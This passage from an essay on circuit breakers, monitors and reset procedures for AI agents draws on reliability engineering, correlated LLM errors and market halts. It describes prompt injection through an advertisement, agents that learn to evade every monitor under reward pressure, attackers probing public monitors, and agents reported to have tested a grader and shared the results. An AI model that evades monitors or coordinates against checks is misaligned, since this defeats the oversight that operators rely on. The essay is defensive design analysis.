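Letting either of two channels trip the breaker gives the fewest misses but nearly doubles the false trips. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect. If any two of three channels can trip the breaker, it misses a violation only when at least two channels miss it. The probability of this is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, where p is the probability that a single channel misses the violation, or about 0.0003 when p is 0.01. The same formula applies to false trips, so this arrangement limits both kinds of error. But common causes remove much of its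 advantage because they can make all three channels wrong at once.

Another arrangement is to run two programs side by side and stop if their results differ. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a Swedish railway system in which such a difference turned the signals red. This kind of system can detect an error in either program unless both give the same wrong result.

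### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program without consulting each other, and a vote among the finished versions determines each result. Supporters expected the versions to fail independently, and Knight and Leveson published a test of that assumption in 1986.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared their output with that of a reference program.

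The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the rest were correct in more than 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected if they failed independently. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. By chance they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

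Some of the shared mistakes came from the geometry in the task. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. Others tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson suggested that the programmers, working separately, made mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem may simply be harder, not because of the specification.

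Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading supporter of the technique, and several of his former students blamed the result on casual development methods and inadequate testing. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They found no evidence that the UCLA study their critics cited had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested the independence assumption on 20 other programs and also rejected it.

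The reply is convincing about independence, but voting still reduced failures a great deal in the experiment. A single version failed in 0.07% of cases on average, while a group of three failed in 0.004%. This reduction was much smaller than expected in theory, because a group of three versions that failed independently would have failed in only about 0.0001% of cases.

Another criticism was that Knight and Leveson counted a group of versions as failing whenever most of them failed, even if their wrong answers differed. They argued that otherwise a program that always aborted could be called reliable. Their definition is right for software that must keep working, but a breaker can safely refuse a write when its channels disagree. To detect disagreement, the channels must compare their calculated totals, because two channels with different wrong totals can both report "no violation".

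Coding agents now make it easy to produce many versions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with a prediction of 115. Many contained the same mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, these programs calculated the circle through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

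Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half the total, and the other 47 averaged 173. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting one bad program. Voting among model-written monitors could also protect the shop from an unusually bad monitor, but it would help less with a mistake that the monitors share.

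Using different models helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by twelve models for 224 problems. Voting among three programs from different models achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, compared with less than 30% when all three came from the same model.

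### Language models that make the same mistakes

A monitor can also be a language model, and then its errors of judgement matter more than its programming. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

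Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. A monitor that checks a refund agent's decisions can make the same mistake.

The 60% figure applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often they were wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this with models choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

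This correlation could seriously weaken a monitor. If an agent and its monitor each misjudge a fraction p of cases, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the monitor misjudges a fraction

p + ρ(1 − p)

of the cases that the agent gets wrong. With p at 0.08 and ρ at 0.56, that is about 60%. A monitor with an overall accuracy of 92% would therefore catch only about 40% of the agent's mistakes. The uncertainty in the measured correlation alone puts the share it misses anywhere from 47% to 71%. Choosing between two answers is also a different task from watching for bad refunds, so the shop would have to measure the overlap on its own cases.

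Buying the monitor from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues tested six leading models and found an average error correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Errors by weaker models that anyone can download had an average correlation of 0.07 with the leading models' errors, but the weaker models were right only 66% of the time.

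A weak model can still be a useful second check. If the measured errors were missed violations, about 4.8% of violations would get past two of the strongest models, while about 3.6% would get past one of them paired with a weak model. But the weak model might flag a third of harmless writes, so it is better suited to choosing cases for further review than to suspending the agent.

Larger panels suffer from the same overlap. The usual way to express this is an effective number of independent judges,

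n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, so n_eff was about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts less than one. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 91% of the time.

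The effective number for human judges was 5.8, but the comparison favors them because Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 people. Many items were also ambiguous, so some of the models' "errors" were defensible readings.

Other work has found similar overlap. Hossain and colleagues calculated an effective number of 3.5 for their ten weaker judges, though they warn that this doesn't mean 3.5 judges could replace the ten. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), thirty numerical estimates from different models carried less information than two independent estimates would. Changing the type of model may not remove the overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested specialized decision models and found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by one of them.

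Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of these results, and they would affect the most accurate models most. If 2% of the key's answers are wrong, they could account for a quarter of the errors of a model with an 8% error rate, and every accurate model would appear to make those same errors. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among their ten weaker judges. But those judges were already wrong on more than a third of items, so this check is less informative about the leading models.

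### Rules that separate protection from control

A chemical plant's control system continually adjusts valves and heaters, while its safety system shuts the process down if, say, the pressure gets too high. IEC 61511, the international standard for such safety systems, generally calls for the two to be separate enough that a fault in the control system cannot disable the shutdown. In the shop, the refund agent corresponds to the control system and the breaker to the safety system.

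US design criteria for nuclear power plants, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, have different requirements for the protection system's independence (Criterion 22) and its separation from control systems (Criterion 24). Under Criterion 24, the protection and control systems can share a component only if the protection that remains after the component fails is still reliable, redundant and independent enough. By this standard, the shop's monitor could share a database connection with the agent only if another adequate monitor would keep working when that connection failed.

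Under NRC guidance, most non-power reactors, such as those used for research and training, can pose an acceptably small risk without this separation, but high-power test reactors may need it. The shop could apply the same reasoning to an agent that can refund at most $50 a day, since the possible loss may not justify a separate safety system.

### What the Therac-25 lost

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, as Leveson and Turner describe in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Some of the patients died. In earlier models, software mainly made the machine more convenient to operate. In the Therac-25, software controlled the whole machine, and its makers removed many of the hardware interlocks, devices that prevent a machine from operating in a dangerous condition. According to Computing Cases'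 *System Safety*, safe operation then depended almost entirely on the software.

A hardware interlock can stop the beam even when the software is wrong. Without it, a single software error could both cause an overdose and disable the check that should have prevented it. In the beta-factor model, removing the interlocks both reduced the number of safeguards and raised β.

After the accidents, the manufacturer announced that it would add a hardware circuit to detect unsafe radiation levels and shut off the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner call this an independent safety mechanism that protects against many hardware failures and software errors. The circuit measures the radiation itself, so it does not need to identify which error caused the overdose.

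According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as omitting a condition the system will encounter, rather than from coding errors like the Therac-25's. Two teams that follow the same incomplete requirements will leave out the same protection, however carefully they write their programs.

A hardware safeguard is not automatically independent. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

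### How extra safeguards can make things worse

Adding components to a system adds ways for it to fail, and Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can reduce overall reliability. For example, voting needs a program to collect the channels' outputs. If three independent channels together miss 0.03% of violations but this program fails on 0.1%, the combined miss rate is about 0.13%, more than four times the rate for the channels alone. The extra channels also need their own credentials and updates, either of which can introduce faults like the one in Cloudflare's kill switch.

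A backup may also lead people to neglect the original safeguard. Supporters of N-version programming argued that each version could be less reliable because voting would make up for it, and one suggestion was to buy programs by mail from hobbyists. With β at 0.1, two safeguards that each miss more than about 6.5% of violations together miss more than a single safeguard that misses 1%. The shop could exceed that 6.5% rate if it tested each monitor less carefully because it had two.

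Agreement between related models can also create false confidence. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, one system appeared significantly better than another when they treated every judge's vote as separate evidence, but not when they counted each test item once.

Direct testing can correct such confidence only when the claimed failure rate is high enough to test. To show with 95% confidence that a pair of safeguards misses no more than 1 violation in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 test violations, with none missed by both safeguards. For critical systems in airliners, where the usual limit is one failure in a billion hours, the same calculation requires about 340,000 years of failure-free operation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming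 independence at such low failure rates, and that expert opinion is too weak a basis for it.

### When an adversary looks for the shared weakness

The beta-factor calculation assumes that violations occur at random. If neither of the shop's monitors checks store credit, a faulty agent might wrongly issue it only occasionally, but a fraudster who discovers the gap can ask for it every time. The two monitors provide no protection against that fraudster, even if they caught 99.9% of violations in testing.

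An attacker can find a gap by trial and error. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 925 chance of getting past both monitors, 1,000 attempts have a 66% chance of at least one success. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance, that falls to about 10%. A breaker that suspends the agent after the first detected attempt makes this search much slower, because somebody has to reset the breaker before the next attempt. But if the monitors are publicly available models, the attacker can practise on copies without alerting the shop.

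The agent can also learn to exploit the gap if training rewards it whenever no monitor flags its behavior, because this favors behavior that all of them miss. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends comparing evaluators' errors on the outputs such an agent can produce, instead of assuming that models with different names or makers are independent. It also proves that, without further assumptions, the evaluators' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all of them share. To find such an error, the shop would need outside evidence, such as regular checks of bank records for refunds that every monitor approved.

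Monitors that use different kinds of evidence are harder to defeat with a single trick. For example, a message requesting a third $40 refund on a $100 order might get past two language models, but it would not change the refund total that a fixed check reads from the payments service.

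## False trips, thresholds and the decision to restart

Every monitor that can trip a breaker adds false alarms. Someone has to decide how much evidence of harm justifies a stop and how much evidence of a repair justifies a restart.

### How likely harm must be

As the calculation for the shop's alarms showed, a stop is worthwhile when the probability that an alarm is genuine exceeds C/(C + L), where C is the cost of a needless stop and L is the harm a stop would prevent. If C is $10,000 and L is $1,000,000, the threshold is 10,000/1,010,000, or about 1%. At that threshold, there are 100 false trips (L/C) for every genuine one.

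An operator can lower the threshold by making stops cheaper. In ITPro, Guccione advises companies to find out which important processes depend on an AI model and to prepare a fallback for each. If staff could take over the suspended work and reduce C to $2,000, the threshold would fall to a probability of 0.2%.

The formula assumes that every stop has the same fixed cost, but one stop can make the next more expensive. Customers may tolerate one delayed refund but leave after the third. The formula also assumes that a stop prevents all the harm. If half of the $1,000,000 is lost before the breaker trips, a stop can save only the other half, and the threshold rises to about 2%.

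Averages are also a poor guide when the harm is irreversible. A 1% chance of losing $1,000,000 costs $10,000 on average, but a company with $800,000 in the bank would not survive the loss. Such a company should stop the system at a lower probability than the formula suggests. Stopping also gives the operator time to investigate and to restart the system if the alarm proves false.

The formula also leaves out the possibility that people will switch off a breaker that trips too often. During the October 2025 outage, AWS engineers turned off an automatic check that kept removing healthy equipment from service. They were right to do so, but a breaker gives no protection while it is off. The operator therefore has to choose a threshold that staff will tolerate, which may be higher than C/(C + L).

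### Ten harmful writes in a million

Suppose a system makes a million writes, of which 10 are harmful. A check catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That is about 1,000 false alarms, so only 9 of the roughly 1,009 flagged writes, or 0.9%, are harmful.

A breaker that trips on every flag would lose money, even though the check is correct on 99.9% of writes. With the costs above, and $1,000,000 at stake in each harmful write, false trips would cost $10 million and genuine trips would save $9 million. There are 111 false trips for every genuine one, and the operator breaks even at 100.

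At a million writes a year, the staff have to deal with about 19 false trips a week. If they lose patience after a month and switch the breaker off, it will have caught, on average, fewer than one of the year's ten harmful writes. A less sensitive breaker that caught only six of the ten, with one false trip a week, would do far more good if the staff left it on all year.

The operator can reduce false trips by waiting for a second flag. If the breaker trips only when two flags occur within 100 writes, and the false flags are independent, the number of false trips falls from 1,000 to fewer than 100. This works for a fault that repeats, such as a series of duplicate refunds. It doesn't work for an agent that deletes a database once. (Requiring a second monitor to agree also reduces false trips, at the cost of more misses.)

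### Why exact invariants raise fewer false alarms

The invariant "refunds never exceed the payment" can avoid the base-rate problem because a correct refund never breaks it. False alarms come only from bad readings, such as when the ledger records a refund before its payment. If this affected 1 harmless write in 100,000, the breaker would have about 10 rather than 1,000 false trips per million writes. With 9 genuine trips, nearly half of all trips would be correct.

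The invariant's drawback is its narrower coverage. If only four of the ten harmful writes were excessive refunds, it would catch at most those four. If it caught all four, 4 of 14 trips, or 29%, would be genuine, still far above the 1% threshold.

An exact condition can still be met when no harm has been done. Suppose a customer pays $80 for a kettle that arrives broken, and the shop refunds the $80 plus $10 for return postage. The refund exceeds the payment, so the breaker trips even though the refund is correct. The shop has to write the condition to allow for return postage.

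A statistical trigger is less reliable at separating harmful writes from harmless ones, because harmless writes vary too. If scores are normally distributed, AgentCity's limit of two standard deviations would flag about 22,800 harmless writes in a million. The shop would have to raise the limit to about 4.3 standard deviations to flag only 10. At that limit, the trigger would catch nine in ten harmful writes only if their scores averaged about 5.5 standard deviations above the average for harmless writes. A duplicate refund would score far lower, because it looks almost exactly like a proper one.

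Faults are easier to detect statistically from many writes than from one. If a fault raises every score by one standard deviation, a single score is weak evidence of it. But the average of 100 independent scores varies only a tenth as much as one score, so the same shift puts the average 10 of its own standard deviations above normal. By then, up to 100 faulty writes have gone through.

A commercial product from Trust3 AI can stop an agent automatically when its security score falls below a set threshold, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. A buyer of such a product needs to know how many harmless actions it flags in a million.

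### Market halts in China and the United States

Stock exchanges publish the price falls that trigger trading halts, so these halts provide evidence of how people behave near a known threshold.

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker for stock trading in January 2016. A 5% change in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% change ended it for the day. The index fell past both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour. The regulator then suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility and speculation. They also delayed price discovery, the process by which buyers and sellers arrive at a price.

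In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% can stop it again, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. The index reached the first threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, but never the second. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines nine trading halts that month across six countries.

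One plausible reason for the different outcomes is the distance between the thresholds. After the first halt in China, a further fall of two percentage points closed the market for the day, so investors who wanted to sell had reason to hurry. In the United States, the next threshold was six points away. But individual investors dominate trading in China, the news was different, and six days are too few to separate these explanations. The outcomes also don't show that the American halts helped, because if shares have really become less valuable, a pause only postpones the fall. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, asked whether it was necessary to pause the market so often during a major fundamental shock, according to MIT Sloan.

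### Whether prices speed towards a threshold

Investors who fear being trapped by a halt can sell before it begins, which pushes the price closer to the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) compare a mathematical model of a market with and without a breaker. In the model with a breaker, volatility and trading rise sharply as the price approaches the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. They report that data from real markets support the model's predictions. In an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also find that a breaker tends to lower the price.

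Other work supports this, though with narrower evidence. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a small group of stocks that reached their individual price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the whole market was within 3% of a halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* derives a magnet effect from theory and proposes basing the halt on volatility instead of price as a partial remedy.

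Sifat and Mohamad (2020) survey the literature on the magnet effect, and researchers disagree about how general it is. The effect is hard to measure because a market that has fallen 6% on bad news may well fall another 1% without any breaker. In a model, researchers can rerun the same day without the breaker, but in real trading they have to estimate what would have happened. A magnet effect would not prove that breakers are harmful overall, and Chen and colleagues conclude that breakers can make investors better or worse off.

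The comparison with an AI agent holds only where somebody can anticipate the breaker and gain by acting first. A refund agent that handles one message at a time, without information about the limit, won't speed up as it approaches ten refunds an hour. But if the shop announced that refunds would stop for the day at $5,000, customers would claim early to avoid missing out, and the total would reach $5,000 sooner. Several agents that share one limit could rush in a similar way if each is rewarded for finishing its own tasks. A planning agent that can read the limit might also make its riskiest writes earlier.

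A halt also hides less information from the shop than from a market. Investors find out what a share is worth by trading it, so a halt keeps them from finding out. The shop can still check whether it has paid a customer twice while the agent is suspended, and its staff can issue urgent refunds by hand. The Chinese experience is therefore a warning about known thresholds set close together, and has little bearing on an exact invariant that a working agent never approaches.

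### Tripping the breaker on purpose

An attacker may trip the breaker deliberately as a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable to its legitimate users, usually by flooding it with traffic. A sensitive breaker can make this much easier. If one forbidden request suspends the refund agent, a customer needs only a message that gets the agent to make one. The first trip, on order 1041, lasted 85 minutes. At that length, five such messages, one after each reset, would keep refunds suspended for about seven hours.

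The attacker may also be using false trips to prepare for the real fraud. After a week of needless stops, the staff may raise the threshold or switch the breaker off, and the attacker can then begin. The base-rate calculation doesn't account for this, because it assumes a steady rate of false alarms, and this attacker can cause as many as they like.

The first defence is to look for trip conditions that outsiders can cause. For example, a customer who disputes a charge after receiving a proper refund can trip a breaker that tests only the totals. The dispute has no effect if the breaker tests each refund against the payment when the agent issues it.

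The shop can also limit a first stop to the conversation that caused it. The agent could no longer refund that customer, but the breaker would suspend refunds to everyone only if an unrelated conversation led to the same violation. An attacker could trigger the wider stop by opening two accounts, but the shop could make this more expensive by counting only accounts with a genuine past purchase. Limiting the first stop risks a second bad request, so it suits attempts that a guard has already refused. If an improper payment has gone through, the shop should suspend all refunds immediately.

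Agents can also trip a control deliberately to learn how it works. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* reports that during OpenAI's July incident, some agents tested a supposed grader, expecting that the tests might end their own runs, and passed the results to other agents.

### Redirecting an agent instead of stopping it

A refusal can include directions to a permitted action. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to buy a shirt again. While fetching a verification code from the user's e-mail, the agent reads an advertisement that tells it to buy diet pills, and it tries to buy them. The request to buy product p2 looks normal on its own, but it is a violation because the number p2 came from the advertisement.

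Their system therefore stores the prompt and every tool's inputs and results as database tables. It treats each tool call as a proposed new row and checks which earlier rows the values came from. In this case the product number has to come from the order history, so the system blocks the call. It sends the agent the rule the call broke, a short explanation and the names of the tables it may use. The agent replies with a database query that takes the product number from the order history, and the system checks that query before allowing the purchase.

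Summers and colleagues tested the value of this feedback on AgentDyn, a set of tasks that includes planted attacks. They varied only the response to a rule violation.

| Response to a violation | Change in tasks completed, compared with no defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| End the run at the first violation | Down 36.2% | Near zero |
| Refuse and report only that the agent broke a security policy | Down 10.5% | Near zero |
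| Refuse and explain the rule and the permitted sources | Up 6.5% | Near zero |

These changes are probably in percentage points, because Summers and colleagues conclude that most runs broke a rule at least once. If so, the agent completed about 55% of tasks with no defence, 18% when the first violation ended the run, and 61% with specific feedback. Ending the run kept the attacker from selling the diet pills, but it often let the attacker block the shirt purchase. The benchmark does not count this denial of service as a successful attack.

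The test probably exaggerates how much stopping would disrupt ordinary use, where most e-mails contain no attack. The researchers had a language model draft rules for each task and checked them by hand, which a shop could not do for every customer. On another benchmark, the model Kimi K2.5 completed fewer tasks with the defence than without it, because some rules were too strict and blocked safe actions.

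There is also evidence that a defence can help an agent finish its work, since an attack that diverts the agent interrupts the task. In one configuration in *SafeHarness* (2026), a set of defences raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.6% to 67.5%.

The security company Check Point reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 experiment. The Finnish technology site ETN reports that offering agents a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking dangerous actions, and that the agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did without any security mechanism. This is much weaker evidence than the published comparison by Summers and colleagues, because ETN gives no figures and the account comes from a vendor whose experiment supports the approach it recommends.

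Check Point recommends redirecting agents that break rules because they are too intent on finishing a task, and immediately and automatically stopping agents that an attacker has hijacked. It considers the first problem much more common. It also warns that users may bypass security mechanisms that interrupt work too readily.

This distinction is hard to apply because both kinds of agent can make the same forbidden request. The results on AgentDyn also suggest that redirecting a hijacked agent can work, as long as the rules cover everything the attacker wants. If the rules might miss something, stopping the agent is better. An agent that tries to buy diet pills can have another chance because the system will check its next purchase too, but one that requests administrator rights should lose its write authority at once.

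### How much to stop

The harm done by a needless stop depends on how much it stops. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published on 12 November, centres its advice to policymakers on the point that a broader shutdown may cause more collateral damage and disruption. Operators can choose a narrow or a broad measure at each level of the technology, such as blocking one network address or many, or disconnecting one chip or a whole data center.

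Feldgoise and colleagues argue that a narrow measure, such as blocking an address or withdrawing an account, might stop a criminal who uses a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may call for several broader measures. They suggest that whoever orders a shutdown should establish where the incident comes from, which measure or measures will stop it with the least disruption, who controls them, and how to verify that they worked. The paper contains no measurements, so it can't show how much disruption a given shutdown would cause.

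A calculation shows how the choice can depend on the strength of the evidence. Suppose a fault in the shop's agent would cost $100,000. Suspending refunds costs $200 and prevents 80% of that harm, while suspending all writes costs $1,000 and prevents all of it. If the probability of a fault is p, the average costs are:

- Doing nothing: 100,000p
- Suspending refunds: 200 + 20,000p
- Suspending all writes: 1,000

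Doing nothing is cheapest when p is below 0.25%, suspending refunds is cheapest from there to 4%, and suspending all writes is cheapest above 4%. The shop could therefore suspend refunds first and extend the suspension to other writes as evidence accumulates. Olivier (2026) likewise recommends reducing an agent's access gradually instead of cutting it off, in *It's a dimmer switch, not a kill switch*, a blog post from the access-control company Cerbos.

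A narrow stop requires more information than a broad one, because the operator has to know which agent is at fault. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* quotes Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga on a kill switch from CrowdStrike, another security company. He said that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it" and that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time.

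### Who may reset the breaker, and on what evidence

The person who resets a breaker needs to weigh the harm from further delay against the possible loss from restarting. A customer-service manager with 200 people waiting for refunds has a strong reason to restart the agent, but the finance department would have to cover the loss if the fault returned. One manager's approval is enough when the possible loss is small, but the shop could require approval from both customer service and finance when it is large.

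The agent must not be able to reset the breaker, directly or through a program it controls. A manager who resets the breaker should not be able to loosen the trip condition in the same step, because raising a limit clears the alarm without fixing its cause. Loosening the condition needs separate approval and a written reason.

CrowdStrike's product keeps a stopped agent from starting again on the affected computers. An authorised administrator triggers the stop, and an audit trail records every action, according to TechRadar. The audit trail can be used in an investigation, but someone still has to decide when to let the agent run again. Another vendor, PointGuard AI, advises customers to investigate the recorded activity, correct the cause and then decide when to restore the agent.

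After finding the cause, staff still have to repair the damage. The consultancy Acora warns that stopping an agent without addressing its changes may only mask the problem, and recommends making sure that staff can trace and reverse them. The next step is to check that the agent has stopped completely. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organization confirms that an agent told to stop can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything. It recommends running the drill before an agent first receives access, and with agents working as a team. Repeating the drill before a reset would reveal a forgotten subagent.

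For order 1041, the manager could ask for the following evidence:

| Condition for a reset | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The shop can explain the violation | The old instructions produce a second refund in a replay of the customer's messages, and the corrected ones do not |
| The damage is repaired | The shop has recovered the second $80 or recorded it as a loss, and no other order shows the same error |
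| Nothing is still running | The agent's job queue is empty, and a dummy refund under its credentials fails |
| The breaker works | A planted violation on a test order trips it |

The first condition is the hardest to meet, and an operator under pressure may skip it. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July after fixing the flaws it had found, but it had not explained why its agents were exchanging messages.

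When nobody can find the cause, the manager has to compare the cost of waiting with the value of further investigation. Suppose another hour of suspension costs $2,000 and a recurrence would cost $1,000,000. The hour is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of restarting a faulty agent by more than 0.2 percentage points. Following a useful lead easily meets that standard, but reading the same log a third time may not. If no leads remain and the risk is still too high, the shop can keep the agent on read-only work.

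### Returning authority in stages

The shop can limit the cost of a mistaken reset by restoring authority gradually. On the first day, the agent might only draft refunds for staff to approve. On the second, it might pay up to 50 refunds of no more than $20 each, which caps the day's loss at $1,000. It would return to its normal limits only after someone had reviewed the results.

An error-free trial period is weaker evidence of a fix than it seems. If the old fault affected 1 refund in 1,000, an agent that still had the fault would have a 74% chance of processing 300 refunds without an error. The shop would need about 3,000 error-free refunds to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1 in 1,000. At 50 a day, that would take two months.

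Staff can learn more by recreating the conditions that led to the violation. The agent made its mistake when a customer wrote twice about the same return, so the shop can take 100 old returns, add a second message to each and run them on a test system. If the uncorrected agent issues a duplicate refund in most cases and the corrected agent does so in none, the repair works for that fault. The trial period is still useful for finding faults the repair introduced.

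Each stage needs its own limits and a rule for returning to an earlier one. If the agent breaks the same invariant while its refunds are capped at $20, the breaker should return it to read-only access. Staff should then reopen the investigation, because their explanation was wrong or incomplete.

### When a breaker can reset itself

A timed automatic reset suits an overloaded web service because waiting can remove the cause. While the breaker blocks calls, the service works through its backlog, and the trial call in the half-open state then tests directly whether it has recovered. The 15-minute halt on a stock exchange similarly gives investors time to read the news and reconsider their orders. In China in January 2016, the halt was not enough, and the index reached the second threshold within minutes of reopening.

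Waiting doesn't fix a refund agent that has the wrong instructions. On the Saturday when the agent wrongly refunded $80 every minute, a breaker that required a manual reset would have limited the loss to $80. With an automatic reset every 15 minutes, the agent would have made another bad payment after each reset, and the loss would have reached about $13,000 by nine on Monday morning. If the wait had started at 15 minutes and doubled after each trip, the agent would have made eight bad payments by then, for a loss of $640.

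A loss of $640 may be acceptable to a shop with nobody working on Sundays. But the doubling only limits how often the agent repeats the violation, and each repetition happens before the breaker can react. If the violation were deleting a customer's records, the agent could delete a second customer's records after the first automatic reset.

Some trips fall between an overload and an unexplained violation. If a product recall pushes refunds above ten an hour, and each one passes the exact checks, the breaker could reset itself when the number of waiting requests falls. The designer can write this into the trip condition by allowing a timed reset only for specified temporary causes. After any other trip, including one whose cause is not clear from the log, a person would have to reset the breaker.
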